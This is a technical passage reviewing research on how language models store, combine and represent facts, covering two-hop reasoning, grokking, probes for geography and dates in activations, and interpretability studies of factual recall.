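The models' mistakes also suggest that they store separate copies of facts. They could answer a new two-hop question if both of its steps had appeared in the same positions in other two-hop questions. But if no two-hop question in training had started with Bob's mother, a model couldn't use that fact as a first step, even though it had learned to answer the single question "Who is Bob's mother?" Models also couldn't use a fact as a second step if it had never appeared as one in training.

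When the models wrote out the intermediate person before answering, their capacity exceeded what two copies would allow and approached the figure for a single table. This makes sense because writing down the name of Bob's mother returns it to the input, so the model can use the same layers again. Asking a model to show its steps may therefore reduce the space it needs to store facts, though it makes answers longer. These models still couldn't always apply a fact in a position where it hadn't appeared during training, so they may not have used the single table as flexibly as the theory suggests.

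The models' activations gave no clear sign of two copies. Johnston and colleagues fitted *linear probes*, which predict a property from a model's activations with a linear function. If a model first identifies Bob's mother, a probe should predict her more accurately than one of Bob's other relations. In the largest model, the best probes for the two had almost the same loss (3.67 and 3.76, compared with 6.47 for guessing). The probes also predicted the intermediate person no better in models that seemed to combine facts than in one that seemed to store each answer. Linear probes may be unable to detect the intermediate step, or the models may not work quite as the capacity measurements suggest.

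When Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relations from 17 to 4, some small models kept storing the two-hop answers individually, which is the least efficient method. These models learned hardly any one-hop facts and failed on all new questions. With 17 relations, storing every answer takes 8.5 times as much space as two copies of the table, but with 4 it takes only twice as much. Training also included ten two-hop questions for every one-hop question, so memorising a two-hop answer reduced the total loss 2.5 times as much as memorising a one-hop answer. Johnston and colleagues think the models filled up with two-hop answers and got stuck. To learn the table, the models would first have had to forget some of these answers, which would have increased the loss.

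### When deriving is cheaper than storing

Models can also move from storing answers to deriving them if they are trained for long enough. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this with a random knowledge graph of 2,000 entities and 40,000 base facts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the base facts and some of the two-hop facts that follow from them. The training set had 7.2 two-hop facts for every base fact that could be used to form them.

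After 14,000 training steps, the model had learned more than 99% of the training facts but had never got more than 9.2% of unseen two-hop facts right. When Wang and colleagues kept training it for about 50 times as long, its accuracy on the unseen facts rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this late improvement *grokking*.

Wang and colleagues traced the change by replacing activations inside the network and checking whether the answer was different. Before the improvement, the model seems to have connected each question directly to its memorised answer. Afterwards, the lower layers found the intermediate entity and the upper layers used it to look up the final one. The upper layers needed their own copy of the base facts, as in Johnston and colleagues' account.

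By a rough count, this solution needs less storage. The training data contained about 40,000 base facts and 274,000 two-hop facts, so storing every fact separately meant storing about 314,000, while two full copies of the base facts come to 80,000. Training penalised large weights, which favours solutions that need less storage. The change came sooner when Wang and colleagues increased this penalty, and also when there were more two-hop facts per base fact. At a ratio of 18, the model got 96.7% of unseen two-hop facts right before it had finished learning the training data. Increasing the number of entities at a fixed ratio did not bring the change sooner.

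These are counts of facts, not measured bits, and the saving is incomplete. A base fact that never served as a second step in training was missing from the upper layers, so the model couldn't use it there. Wang and colleagues saw no improvement on questions that depended on such facts, even after 2 million training steps.

Grokked models were more successful at comparing the attributes of two entities, even when those entities had never appeared in a comparison during training. A likely reason is that the model can look up both values at the same time, so it doesn't need a second copy of the facts in its later layers. Finding the differences between companies in Lu and colleagues' experiment is a similar task, since the model could look up both longitudes at once. The failure there was therefore probably due more to the training, the overload or the difficulty of subtraction than to a basic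 limit of transformers.

### Structure that isn't cheaper

Wang and colleagues' explanation assumes that deriving a fact takes less space than storing it. But models sometimes learn structure even when doing so saves no space. Noroozizadeh and colleagues, whose models formed a kind of map of a graph, used an especially difficult test. They had a model memorise a star-shaped graph, in which many paths of equal length lead out from a central node. Given the node at the end of a path, the model had to list the whole path, starting from the centre.

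The hard step is from the centre to the first node on the path, because the model has to choose among all the paths. If it has stored only a list of neighbouring nodes, it must trace the path back from its end, link by link, before it writes anything. Noroozizadeh and colleagues argue that learning to do this without help on the intermediate steps should take exponentially longer as paths grow. Yet transformers trained on all the links and some of the complete paths could find the remaining paths, even in very large graphs.

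With the map, the model can find the right path by comparing distances, without following every link. It therefore answers questions about paths it has never seen and saves space on derivable facts, because it doesn't store each path separately.

The saving on paths doesn't explain why the map forms. The map appeared even when the researchers trained models only on links, with no paths to save space on. It also appeared when the model had enough room for a list of links, and when the map was no shorter than that list. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a partial explanation in a much simpler model called Node2Vec, which learns a vector for each node. Gradient training on such a model tends to pick up the broadest patterns of connection in a graph, even when nothing limits the model's size. They don't know whether this also explains the map in transformers.

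Positions on a map only approximate the facts that a list of links would store exactly, and they can suggest connections that don't exist. The models also needed to see the links in both directions to learn the large graphs, so the reversal curse remains a problem. Noroozizadeh and colleagues add that the evidence for this kind of reasoning so far comes only from symbolic tasks.

### Combining facts in larger models

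The models in these experiments trained from scratch on simple artificial data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested full-sized language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on two-hop questions. They fine-tuned the models on pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", with each fact in 30 wordings. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born. They tested the models on another 243 pairs, whose two-hop questions were not in the training data.

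The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step. When they didn't write it out, their accuracy was no better than chance. For the models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, the loss on the correct answer was about the same as on a random one. As in Berglund and colleagues' experiment, learning the facts did not reduce the number of bits needed for what followed from them.

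One possible cause was that the model had stored the facts in the wrong layers. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this by training only the early layers on marriages and only later layers on birthplaces, but accuracy stayed near chance. They also had reason to doubt this explanation, because if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by luck. They suspect that the representation a model uses to produce "Hay" as an answer isn't suitable for looking up facts about Hay. Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to the same kind of mismatch.

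The models did better when related facts appeared in the same document during fine-tuning or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created her favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right across 17 sets of facts, although it knew only about 65% of the real-world facts involved. Since its original training text could not have mentioned these invented people, it must have combined the two facts internally.

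Some of the disagreement between studies may come from how much a model stands to gain by learning the rule. A model that sees only one derived fact for every two base facts can memorise it at little cost, but at 18 derived facts for every base fact, memorising them all is very wasteful. The experiments line up fairly well on this scale:

| Experiment | Derived facts per base fact in training | Did the model derive new answers without writing out steps? |
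|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, invented facts only | 0.5 | No |
| Lu and colleagues, differences | 1 | No sign of it |
| Johnston and colleagues, 4 relations | about 4 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, lower ratio | 7.2 | Yes, after very long training |
| Johnston and colleagues, 17 relations | about 17 | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, higher ratio | 18 | Yes, almost immediately |

The experiments also differ in model size, training time and type of question, so the ratio may not be the only cause. For instance, the ratio can't explain why Llama 3 8B could combine real and invented facts, because its fine-tuning included no two-hop questions. Its original training had presumably taught it to look up facts about Scala from many starting points. Nobody knows what the ratio is in ordinary training text, and it probably varies widely. Text about Paris contains many statements that follow from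 its being in France, while a little-known person's birthplace may appear once, with nothing derived from it.

The experiments that measured capacity used very small models. The largest in Lu and colleagues' tests of redundancy had 41 million parameters, only 2.6 million of them outside the embedding table, and Johnston and colleagues' largest had 15 million. The studies of larger models mostly measured whether the answers were right, which is weak evidence of how much space the facts take up. *The Cost of Compression* comes closest to measuring storage in a larger model. It tested derived answers in an 8-billion-parameter model, but that model stored the new facts in a small set of added weights. A large model has more layers that can hold second copies of its facts, and it may have enough spare capacity that training does little to remove those copies.

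## Places, dates and categories read from model activations

Measuring how many facts a model can hold means training many models on specially prepared data, which takes a lot of computation if the models are large. Examining an existing model takes much less. As a language model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, and researchers can check what information these numbers contain. If the activations for the name "Lyon" contain the city's latitude and longitude, the model may have organised its information about places into a map. Such a map would not necessarily be more compact than a list of separate facts about each place.

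The standard tool is the linear probe. Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters that Meta released in 2023, computes 4,096 activations for each token at each layer. A probe for latitude multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

predicted latitude = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆.

Researchers supply the true latitudes of some places and let a computer find the values of b and w that give the smallest squared errors, with a penalty for large weights. They then test the probe on other places and report

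R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the true values).

If R² is 0.75, the errors are typically half as large as they would be from always guessing the average. R² is negative if the predictions are worse than that guess.

### A map and a timeline

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected six sets of names and ran each name through the Llama-2 models. They fitted probes to the activations at the last token of the name. In most of their tests the model saw nothing but the name, so the text contained no other clue to where or when. The probes had these values of R² on names that the researchers had set aside for testing:

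| What the probe predicted | Names | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of newspaper headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

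Gurnee and Tegmark took their results as evidence that language models learn something coherent that reflects the real world, rather than only a huge collection of superficial statistics. When they plotted the locations and dates predicted by linear probes, the places formed a rough map of the world and the people a rough timeline. More flexible, nonlinear probes were hardly more accurate, which suggests that the models already represent this information linearly. Probes fitted without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that type. The researchers also found single neurons whose activity followed location or date, although nobody had trained them to do so.

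The researchers saw a possible flaw in this reading. A model might have a separate feature for each country, active only for places in that country. A probe could then give each feature a weight equal to its country's latitude, which would put every place near the centre of its country. The map would come from the latitudes the researchers supplied, and the model would only represent which country each place is in.

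To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when they fitted the probe. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the target's true position than it put the target itself. Random predictions would score 0.5. For Llama-2-7B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the probe had seen no places in the country, which is still much better than chance. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.129 and 0.133), but nearly every century has a neighbour on each side to guide the probe. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map and acknowledge that the model could have features for groups of countries.

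### The same test on word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test on the same places and historical figures with *static word vectors*. Each word's vector is a fixed list of 300 numbers that summarises which other words it tends to appear near. A name's vector is the average of its words' vectors. No network processes the name, so anything a probe finds must come from fixed associations between words.

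| Source of the prediction | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec word vectors | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, before the first layer | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pythia-2.8B, best layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| The true country or century and nothing else | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

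Word associations alone account for about half of the variance. The GloVe vectors for names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those for western places are closer to those for American universities. "Dengue" and "mozambican" are associated with southern places. No single word gives a place's coordinates, but a probe can estimate them by combining thousands of these associations.

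The language models do much better, partly because they can work out which place or person a name refers to. The average of the vectors for "Paris" and "Texas" is a poor guide to a town in Texas. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector for each Wikipedia article. These vectors reached 0.79 on both coordinates and 0.80 on year of death. On the same items, Llama-2-7B reached 0.89 and 0.90 on coordinates and 0.82 on year of death. (The comparison is a little unfair to the language model, because the article vectors come with the identity of the place already settled, and Gurnee and Tegmark built their list of places from Wikipedia.)

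Pythia-2.8B and the article vectors had almost the same R², but the median distance between predicted and true locations was 1,192 km for Pythia-2.8B and 2,448 km for the article vectors. For Llama-2-7B it was 758 km. R² is based on squared errors, so a few very large misses can outweigh many small improvements.

### Mostly the country and the century

The last row of the table shows that a probe can get a high R² from coarse information. Guessing the average coordinates of the places in a place's country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than those for Llama-2-7B, even though the guesses use no information about where places lie within their countries. Knowing only the century in which someone died gives an R² of nearly 1 for the year of death.

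Barenholtz also checked whether the probes put places in the right order within each country. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with about 0.05 for GloVe. For dates within the same century, the correlation was 0.12 for Llama-2-7B and lower for Pythia. When Barenholtz replaced each place's prediction with the average prediction for its true country, the R² of Llama-2-7B rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The differences the probe predicted within a country were therefore mostly noise.

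The activations contain somewhat more local detail than this suggests. Barenholtz removed everything from them that a linear function could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to the remainder. Its R² was almost zero, because the differences between countries had gone, but it ordered places within countries better than the original probe, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53. Fitting a probe to the whole world mainly reduces errors between countries, which are the largest, and this seems to make the probe less accurate within them. The same procedure hardly helped with dates, where the correlation within centuries only rose to 0.13.

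In a harder test that left out whole continents, Llama-2-7B's R² fell to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average. With the Americas left out, half of the predicted longitudes were wrong by more than 150 degrees. Word vectors and Pythia also failed. When Barenholtz left out long periods of history instead, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2-7B and negative for the word vectors.

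We'd expect these failures if the activations mainly record which country or region a place belongs to, because a probe couldn't then learn where to put Brazil from places in Europe and Asia. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a single country, its neighbours stayed in, and features they shared with it could guide the probe. But the continent test doesn't rule out a map inside the model, because a linear formula fitted to one part of a curved map would misplace locations elsewhere.

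Barenholtz argues that accurate probes can't show that language models have a map, which leaves open whether they do. That seems right, at least for the two models tested, which are small and date from 2023. Larger models may have more local detail. Gurnee and Tegmark guessed that models locate a place by combining reference points at several scales, from continents down to neighbourhoods. A model with good reference points for countries but few below that level would produce roughly what Barenholtz found.

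### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically how maps and timelines can arise from word counts. For any two words i and j they calculate

M = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words appear close together and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if the words had nothing to do with each other. M is 0 for unrelated words and about 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts. Earlier work had established that word2vec, a common method for making word vectors, in effect finds the main patterns (the leading eigenvectors) in the table of all these values.

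Karkada and colleagues then assume that, for words such as the months, M depends only on the time between them. Relative to chance, January and February would appear together as often as June and July. Real text follows this rule closely. They prove that the main patterns in such a table are waves. The slowest two complete one cycle per year, a quarter of a cycle apart, and plotting one against the other arranges the months in a circle. Historical years form an open curve because they have a first and a last. Places form a curved sheet.

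Linear probes work on these curves because a sum of waves can approximate a straight line. With r waves, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a timeline and 1/√r for a map. Halving the error may therefore take twice as many waves for dates and four times as many for places. The theory covers only word vectors, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in language models, including for the 48 contiguous US states.

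The regularity is spread over a large part of the vocabulary. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all the values of M for pairs of months, the months still formed a circle. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" appears more often near "August", so the months can be put in order from how often they appear near other words.

Text therefore contains a lot of redundancy of this kind. The twelve months form 66 pairs, but if M depends only on the gap between two months, six numbers and the order of the months determine all 66 values. A model still has to store each word's position on the circle, just as a map needs a position for each town.

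Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, looked for similar structure in the output of commercial models that turn a text into a single vector. They took pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as early and late speeches, and added up the differences between their vectors to get an axis. They ranked other texts by how well their vectors lined up with this axis. Three pairs put US State of the Union speeches from 1988 to 2019 in nearly the right order with one model (Kendall's τ = 0.79, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random) and roughly the right order with another (0.59). With two pairs of places per axis, the correlation with true position was 0.80 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. The Statue of Liberty was placed far from New York, perhaps because it has replicas all over the world, or because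 "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

Feuerstein and colleagues also tried the method on daily news from 2020 to 2025. It worked for dates between those that defined the axis but failed for dates outside them. They conclude that the axis reflects how news content changed over that period, and is not a general scale of time. Probes have much the same problem when they have to predict a missing continent.

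### From R² to bits

R² can be turned into a number of bits if the values and the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The entropy of such a distribution, measured to a fixed precision, depends on its variance σ² through the term ½ log₂ σ². A prediction leaves a variance of (1 − R²)σ², so it saves

½ log₂(1/(1 − R²)) bits.

The formula gives a saving of exactly one bit for an R² of 0.75, because halving the typical error halves the range left to search. A place has two coordinates, so its total saving is the sum of the savings for each.

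| Source of the prediction | Bits about a place's coordinates | Bits about a year of death |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| The true country or century | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Bits needed in full | about 27 | about 11.5 |

The last row assumes that a place can be in any of the world's 149 million square kilometres of land, and that a death can fall in any of 2,800 years. Even an R² as high as 0.88 fails to supply about 24 of the 27 bits needed to identify a place's square kilometre.

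These figures are only approximate, because neither the places nor the errors follow a Gaussian distribution. A cruder calculation gives some idea of how far off they might be. Half of Llama-2-7B's predictions are within 758 km of the truth, and a circle of that radius covers 1.8 million square kilometres. A code could use one bit to record whether the place is inside the circle, then 20.8 bits to locate it if it is inside or 27.2 bits if it is outside. The average is 25 bits, a saving of 2.2 bits, compared with 3.1 from the Gaussian formula. For the Wikipedia article vectors, which give much larger errors, the same code saves only half a bit, compared with 2.3 from the formula. By both methods, the saving is a small part of the total.

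A two-part code must also include the probe. The two probes for Llama-2-7B together have 8,192 weights, which take about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. At 3.1 bits per place, they save about 123,000 bits on 39,585 places, so the full code would be slightly longer than a plain list of coordinates. But Barenholtz also fitted probes to just the 300 directions in which the activations vary most, and R² fell only to 0.86 and 0.87. Anyone with the model and the list of names can work out these directions, so the code needs to include only the probes' 600 weights, which take about 10,000 bits and save about 114,000. Most of the information therefore comes from the activations rather than the probe.

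The table shows what a linear probe can find, which may be less than the model stores. A model that can give a city's latitude to two decimal places must store more than 3.1 bits about where the city is, regardless of what a probe finds in the activations at the end of its name.

### What a country label costs

Even if knowing a place's country saves 4.9 bits on its coordinates, a model would not save space by storing the country for each place, because a label for one of 195 countries takes log₂ 195 = 7.6 bits. For 39,585 places, the labels would take about 300,000 bits and save about 190,000. The average coordinates of the 195 countries would take another 5,000, so the model would need over 110,000 bits more than if it stored only the coordinates of each place.

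A better code could reduce this loss, but at best the label would save as many bits on the coordinates as it takes to store. Anyone who knows where the borders are can work out the country from exact coordinates, so the coordinates already contain all the information in the label. In the same way, writing "19" before "87" doesn't make the year 1987 any shorter, because the century is part of the year.

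Storing a country label for each place saves space overall only because many other facts also depend on the country. If a model must also give each place's continent, main language, currency and telephone code, it can look them all up in one table of countries. Stored separately, the continent would take up to 2.3 bits per place and the currency several more, which together exceed the 2.7 bits that the label loses on coordinates. The class labels in the catalogue of species saved space in the same way. If the model must also answer which country a place is in, it needs the label anyway, and the 4.9-bit saving on coordinates requires no extra storage.

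Country may stand out so clearly in the activations because Llama-2-7B was trained only to predict text, and a town's country affects far more of the words around the town's name than its exact latitude does.

### Categories

Language models also represent categories of animals and plants geometrically. A model ends with a table of vectors, one for each token, which it uses to score possible next words. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) used these vectors from Gemma and LLaMA-3 to estimate vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts.

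Park and colleagues reasoned that changing the concept "bird" to "fish" should change which kind of animal a text is about, but not whether it is about an animal. The vector for "bird" should therefore be the vector for "animal" plus a second vector at right angles to it. Categories on the same level, such as mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, should form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories, a tetrahedron for four, and so on. They found both patterns in the models.

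In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that these patterns would appear in almost any set of vectors with enough dimensions. Categories they made up from random words also formed simplices. They found the same geometry in vectors from an untrained model after applying the same rescaling as Park and colleagues.

The right angles can arise without training. Suppose the vectors for "robin", "owl", "trout" and "salmon" all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as random vectors with thousands of components nearly are. If a category's vector is the average of its members, "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and "bird" is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference between them is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is exactly at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues' method is more elaborate than taking an average, but it also estimates a category's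 vector from the words in it. A parent category includes its child's words, and this overlap alone can produce the pattern. If "bird" is compared with an unrelated category, such as tools, the right angle disappears even for random vectors, so a control with shuffled parents doesn't show that the pattern comes from training.

The criticism is convincing for these two patterns, but other evidence shows that trained models do reflect the hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) apply the theory of Karkada and colleagues to WordNet. They find that words appear together less often when more steps separate them in the hierarchy. In their fitted curve for organisms, M falls by about 70% with each step. They prove that if M depends only on the number of steps, the main patterns in the word vectors run from coarse distinctions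 to fine ones. After a pattern that all the words share, the first split separates plants from animals, the next splits separate birds from fish and flowers from trees, and later ones separate a daisy from a poppy.

Nava and Wyart tested this on thousands of small hierarchies of 15 words each. The vectors of both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the predicted patterns much better than they did when the researchers shuffled the words. An untrained model should fail this test, since nothing in its vectors links "owl" to "robin" more than to "daisy". Nava and Wyart's theory also reproduces the right angles that Park and colleagues found. Nava and Wyart conclude that the hierarchy in the vectors is real but follows from word statistics and needs no special mechanism for handling categories.

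Their account covers only single-token words with one meaning. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines names that span several tokens and the middle layers of models, so it can include facts such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. According to Nava and Wyart, this work shows that a linear function can predict a category's representation from a member's.

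The splits alone don't make the vectors shorter. A hierarchy of 15 words has 15 patterns, so keeping them all takes as many numbers per word as giving each word its own direction. A model saves space only if it drops the finest patterns, and then it can no longer distinguish a daisy from a poppy. The hierarchy allows a much shorter description, because the tree and the two numbers that define the fitted curve are enough to calculate M for all 105 pairs of words. A table of vectors therefore uses only part of the redundancy in the text.

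### Readable but not compressed

The Wikipedia article vectors are literally a lookup table. Each article has its own row of 300 numbers, and the table holds no information about an article outside its row. At 16 bits per number, a row takes 4,800 bits. A linear probe can still find a place's rough coordinates in its row, with an R² about the same as for Pythia-2.8B's activations and well below the R² for Llama-2-7B's. So a linear probe succeeding is not evidence against a lookup table.

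A language model's parameters have to connect each place name with whatever the probe finds, even though they don't contain a ready-made table of places. Some of this information comes from the words in the name, as with "Iowa's Dallas County". The rest has to be stored separately for each place. At 3.1 bits each, all 39,585 places take about 123,000 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, that would fill about 61,000 of Llama-2-7B's 7 billion parameters, which is too small a share to put any real pressure on the model to store coordinates economically.

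A model might store a place's coordinates as separate facts, or it might store the place's country, language and neighbouring towns, from which rough coordinates follow without extra storage. Only the second saves space, but a probe would work equally well in either case. The results for word vectors make the second more likely for much of what probes find, because coordinates follow from word associations even where no model was trained to learn them. These results are therefore good evidence that a place's location is partly redundant given other facts about it, but much weaker evidence that language models store less because of this redundancy.

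A map also saves space only if the model uses it. The 39,585 places form about 783 million pairs. Storing which place in each pair is further north would take 783 million bits, whereas storing the exact coordinates of every place takes only about 1.1 million. A model that answers such questions by comparing coordinates saves nearly all of that space, but a model whose coordinates can be read from its activations and play no part in its answers saves nothing, because it still has to store the answers it gives.

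Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe can't distinguish these cases, and they looked for more direct evidence of use. They took one neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activity varies with release dates and fixed that activity at different levels while the model completed sentences about when a song, a film and a book were written. Changing the level changed the predicted decade in all three cases. This shows that the neuron affects the dates the model predicts, but three sentences are too few to show that the model generally works out dates from a timeline. Studies of the steps by which a model recalls a fact offer more evidence of which features it uses.

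A capacity experiment like the one Lu and colleagues ran on companies would directly measure how much space a model saves by using geography. Two models of the same size could learn the same places, countries and languages, one with the true coordinates and the other with the coordinates shuffled among the places. If the first model could store more facts, the difference would show the saving. None of these probing studies made that comparison.

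## What is found when factual recall is taken apart

Capacity experiments and probes don't show how a model gets from a name to a stored answer. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have tried to trace this process inside trained models. If a model derives some facts from others, it should use the same steps for many facts, and tracing the computation might reveal those steps.

The two kinds of component that matter here are *attention heads*, which copy information from one token to another, and *MLP layers*, which process each token separately. Each MLP layer contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs a large number if the sum is high and almost nothing if it is low.

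### Which sport an athlete plays

In December 2023 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published a detailed study of how Pythia-2.8B recalls one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. The model had to complete sentences such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", after one worked example about golf. From several thousand athletes in Wikidata, the team kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The threshold removes many lucky guesses, which matter because a model choosing among the three sports at random would be right about a third of the time.

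The team then simplified the model piece by piece and checked how many sports it still got right. The sport could be read from the activations at the last token of the name. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a fixed linear function of those activations, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. When they also removed the text before the name and switched off the attention heads from layer 2 onwards, accuracy was still 94% with enough MLP layers, and 85% with only those up to layer 6.

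When an athlete's name is two tokens long, the first two layers mostly add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. Five MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, then turn this sum into activations from which a linear function can extract the athlete's sport. These five layers gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

Adding a score for the first name to a score for the surname can't reliably identify basketball players, because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would together score exactly as much as Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The five layers must therefore respond to combinations of names, and the team wanted to know how.

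### Two explanations that failed

The simplest explanation was that individual neurons detect full names. For example, a neuron might respond when the first name is Michael or Tim and the surname is Jordan or Duncan. It would also respond wrongly to Tim Jordan, but each athlete would activate a different set of neurons, so the errors would mostly cancel out. Under this explanation, the layers would not depend on one another, and the same neurons would supply every fact about an athlete.

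Google DeepMind's tests contradicted this. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers clearly damaged performance, especially when those connections came from layer 2. The team also disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts the model knew about Michael Jordan. Different facts mostly depended on different neurons. The effects were even moderately correlated for only one pair of facts, both of which were years (his NBA draft and an Olympic Games).

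Another test measured where the model combines the two names. For each neuron, the team calculated

E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither name),

where E is the neuron's average activity. The result is 0 for a neuron that only adds up contributions from the two names, and 1 for a neuron that has an activity of 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise. The neurons that feed directly into the main attention head for extracting the sport typically produced only about 23% of the total effect themselves. Earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

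The results did not fit a pure form of the other explanation. In that explanation, the early layers scramble every name into a practically random vector, so that similar names no longer look alike, and the later layers match these vectors to sports. Computer scientists call such scrambling *hashing*. Under pure hashing, a linear probe could not detect the sport until the later layers had looked it up, but the probe's accuracy on new athletes rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, though with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations, whereas pure hashing would treat both alike.

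The MLP layers may still do some hashing. They went 60–70% of the way to destroying the simple additive relation between names, compared with 20–40% for layers with random weights. But the team found the idea of partial hashing extremely hard to test, because almost any result fits it.

The team found one neuron that made some sense. Given a baseball player and another athlete, it was more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. But it also responded to the word "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links", so it was not simply a baseball detector. The team concluded that it had "mostly failed" to explain how the five layers work.

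### Whether there was anything to find

The team came to think that there was nothing of this kind to find, and argued that pure memorisation has no meaningful intermediate steps. General features such as "the first name is George" survive through all five layers but hardly help to determine the sport. Google DeepMind points out that one can always describe a neuron exactly by listing its output for every athlete, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. For 50,000 neurons and 1,500 athletes, this description has 75 million entries, while the list of each athlete's sport, which it is meant to explain, has 1,500.

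The team could easily write out what the network had stored about these athletes but could not explain how the weights produce it. Choosing among three sports takes 1.58 bits, so the 1,500 answers take about 2,400 bits, not counting the names. The five layers have more than 250 million weights and presumably store a great many other facts. The failure to explain the weights is therefore weak evidence about how far the facts can be compressed.

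The failure also does not prove that the facts are arbitrary, because researchers can fail to find steps that exist. The team tested strong versions of two hypotheses, and many weaker or more complicated ones remain.

An athlete's sport isn't purely memorised, because the name can hint at it. Before any of the five layers had processed the name, a probe could give the sport of 50% of new athletes, compared with 33% for guessing. This would save less than 0.1 bits per athlete if every name gave an equally good hint, or 0.4 bits if a quarter of the names gave the sport away and the rest gave no hint. Most of the 1.58 bits would remain in both cases.

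Many real facts similarly belong in the team's category of "memorisation with rules of thumb". Researchers interpreting a model can hope to find the rules for these facts, such as a link between a name's cultural origin and a sport.

A reader of the study suggested that models might learn some facts through coincidences with other facts, as people do with mnemonics. In base64, a code for writing data as text, "VA==" stands for the letter T, which someone could remember because VA and T make VAT, or value added tax. If models do something similar, they might recall each fact through meaningful steps that no other fact shares, and a search for general steps would miss them.

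Nobody seems to have tested this idea on the athletes. Coincidences might help a model learn from fewer examples, as the reader suggested, but they can't save much space on arbitrary facts. If a fact has 1,000 possible values, only about one in 1,000 existing associations will lead to the right value. Specifying which association to use then takes about 10 bits, as many as storing the value itself.

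### Parts that many facts share

Other parts of factual recall are easier to understand because they serve many facts at once. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how Pythia-2.8B completes sentences such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the relation, "is in the country of", and raise the scores of many countries, almost regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because these contributions add up, although most of them would not be enough alone.

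The heads that read the subject often extract facts irrelevant to the question. One still raises the score of "basketball" when the question is which country Michael Jordan comes from. Another extracts several related facts about countries, including currencies and cities. A head can only pass on what earlier layers have supplied, so this behaviour isn't clear evidence of compression. The model could have stored the currency separately or derived it from the country.

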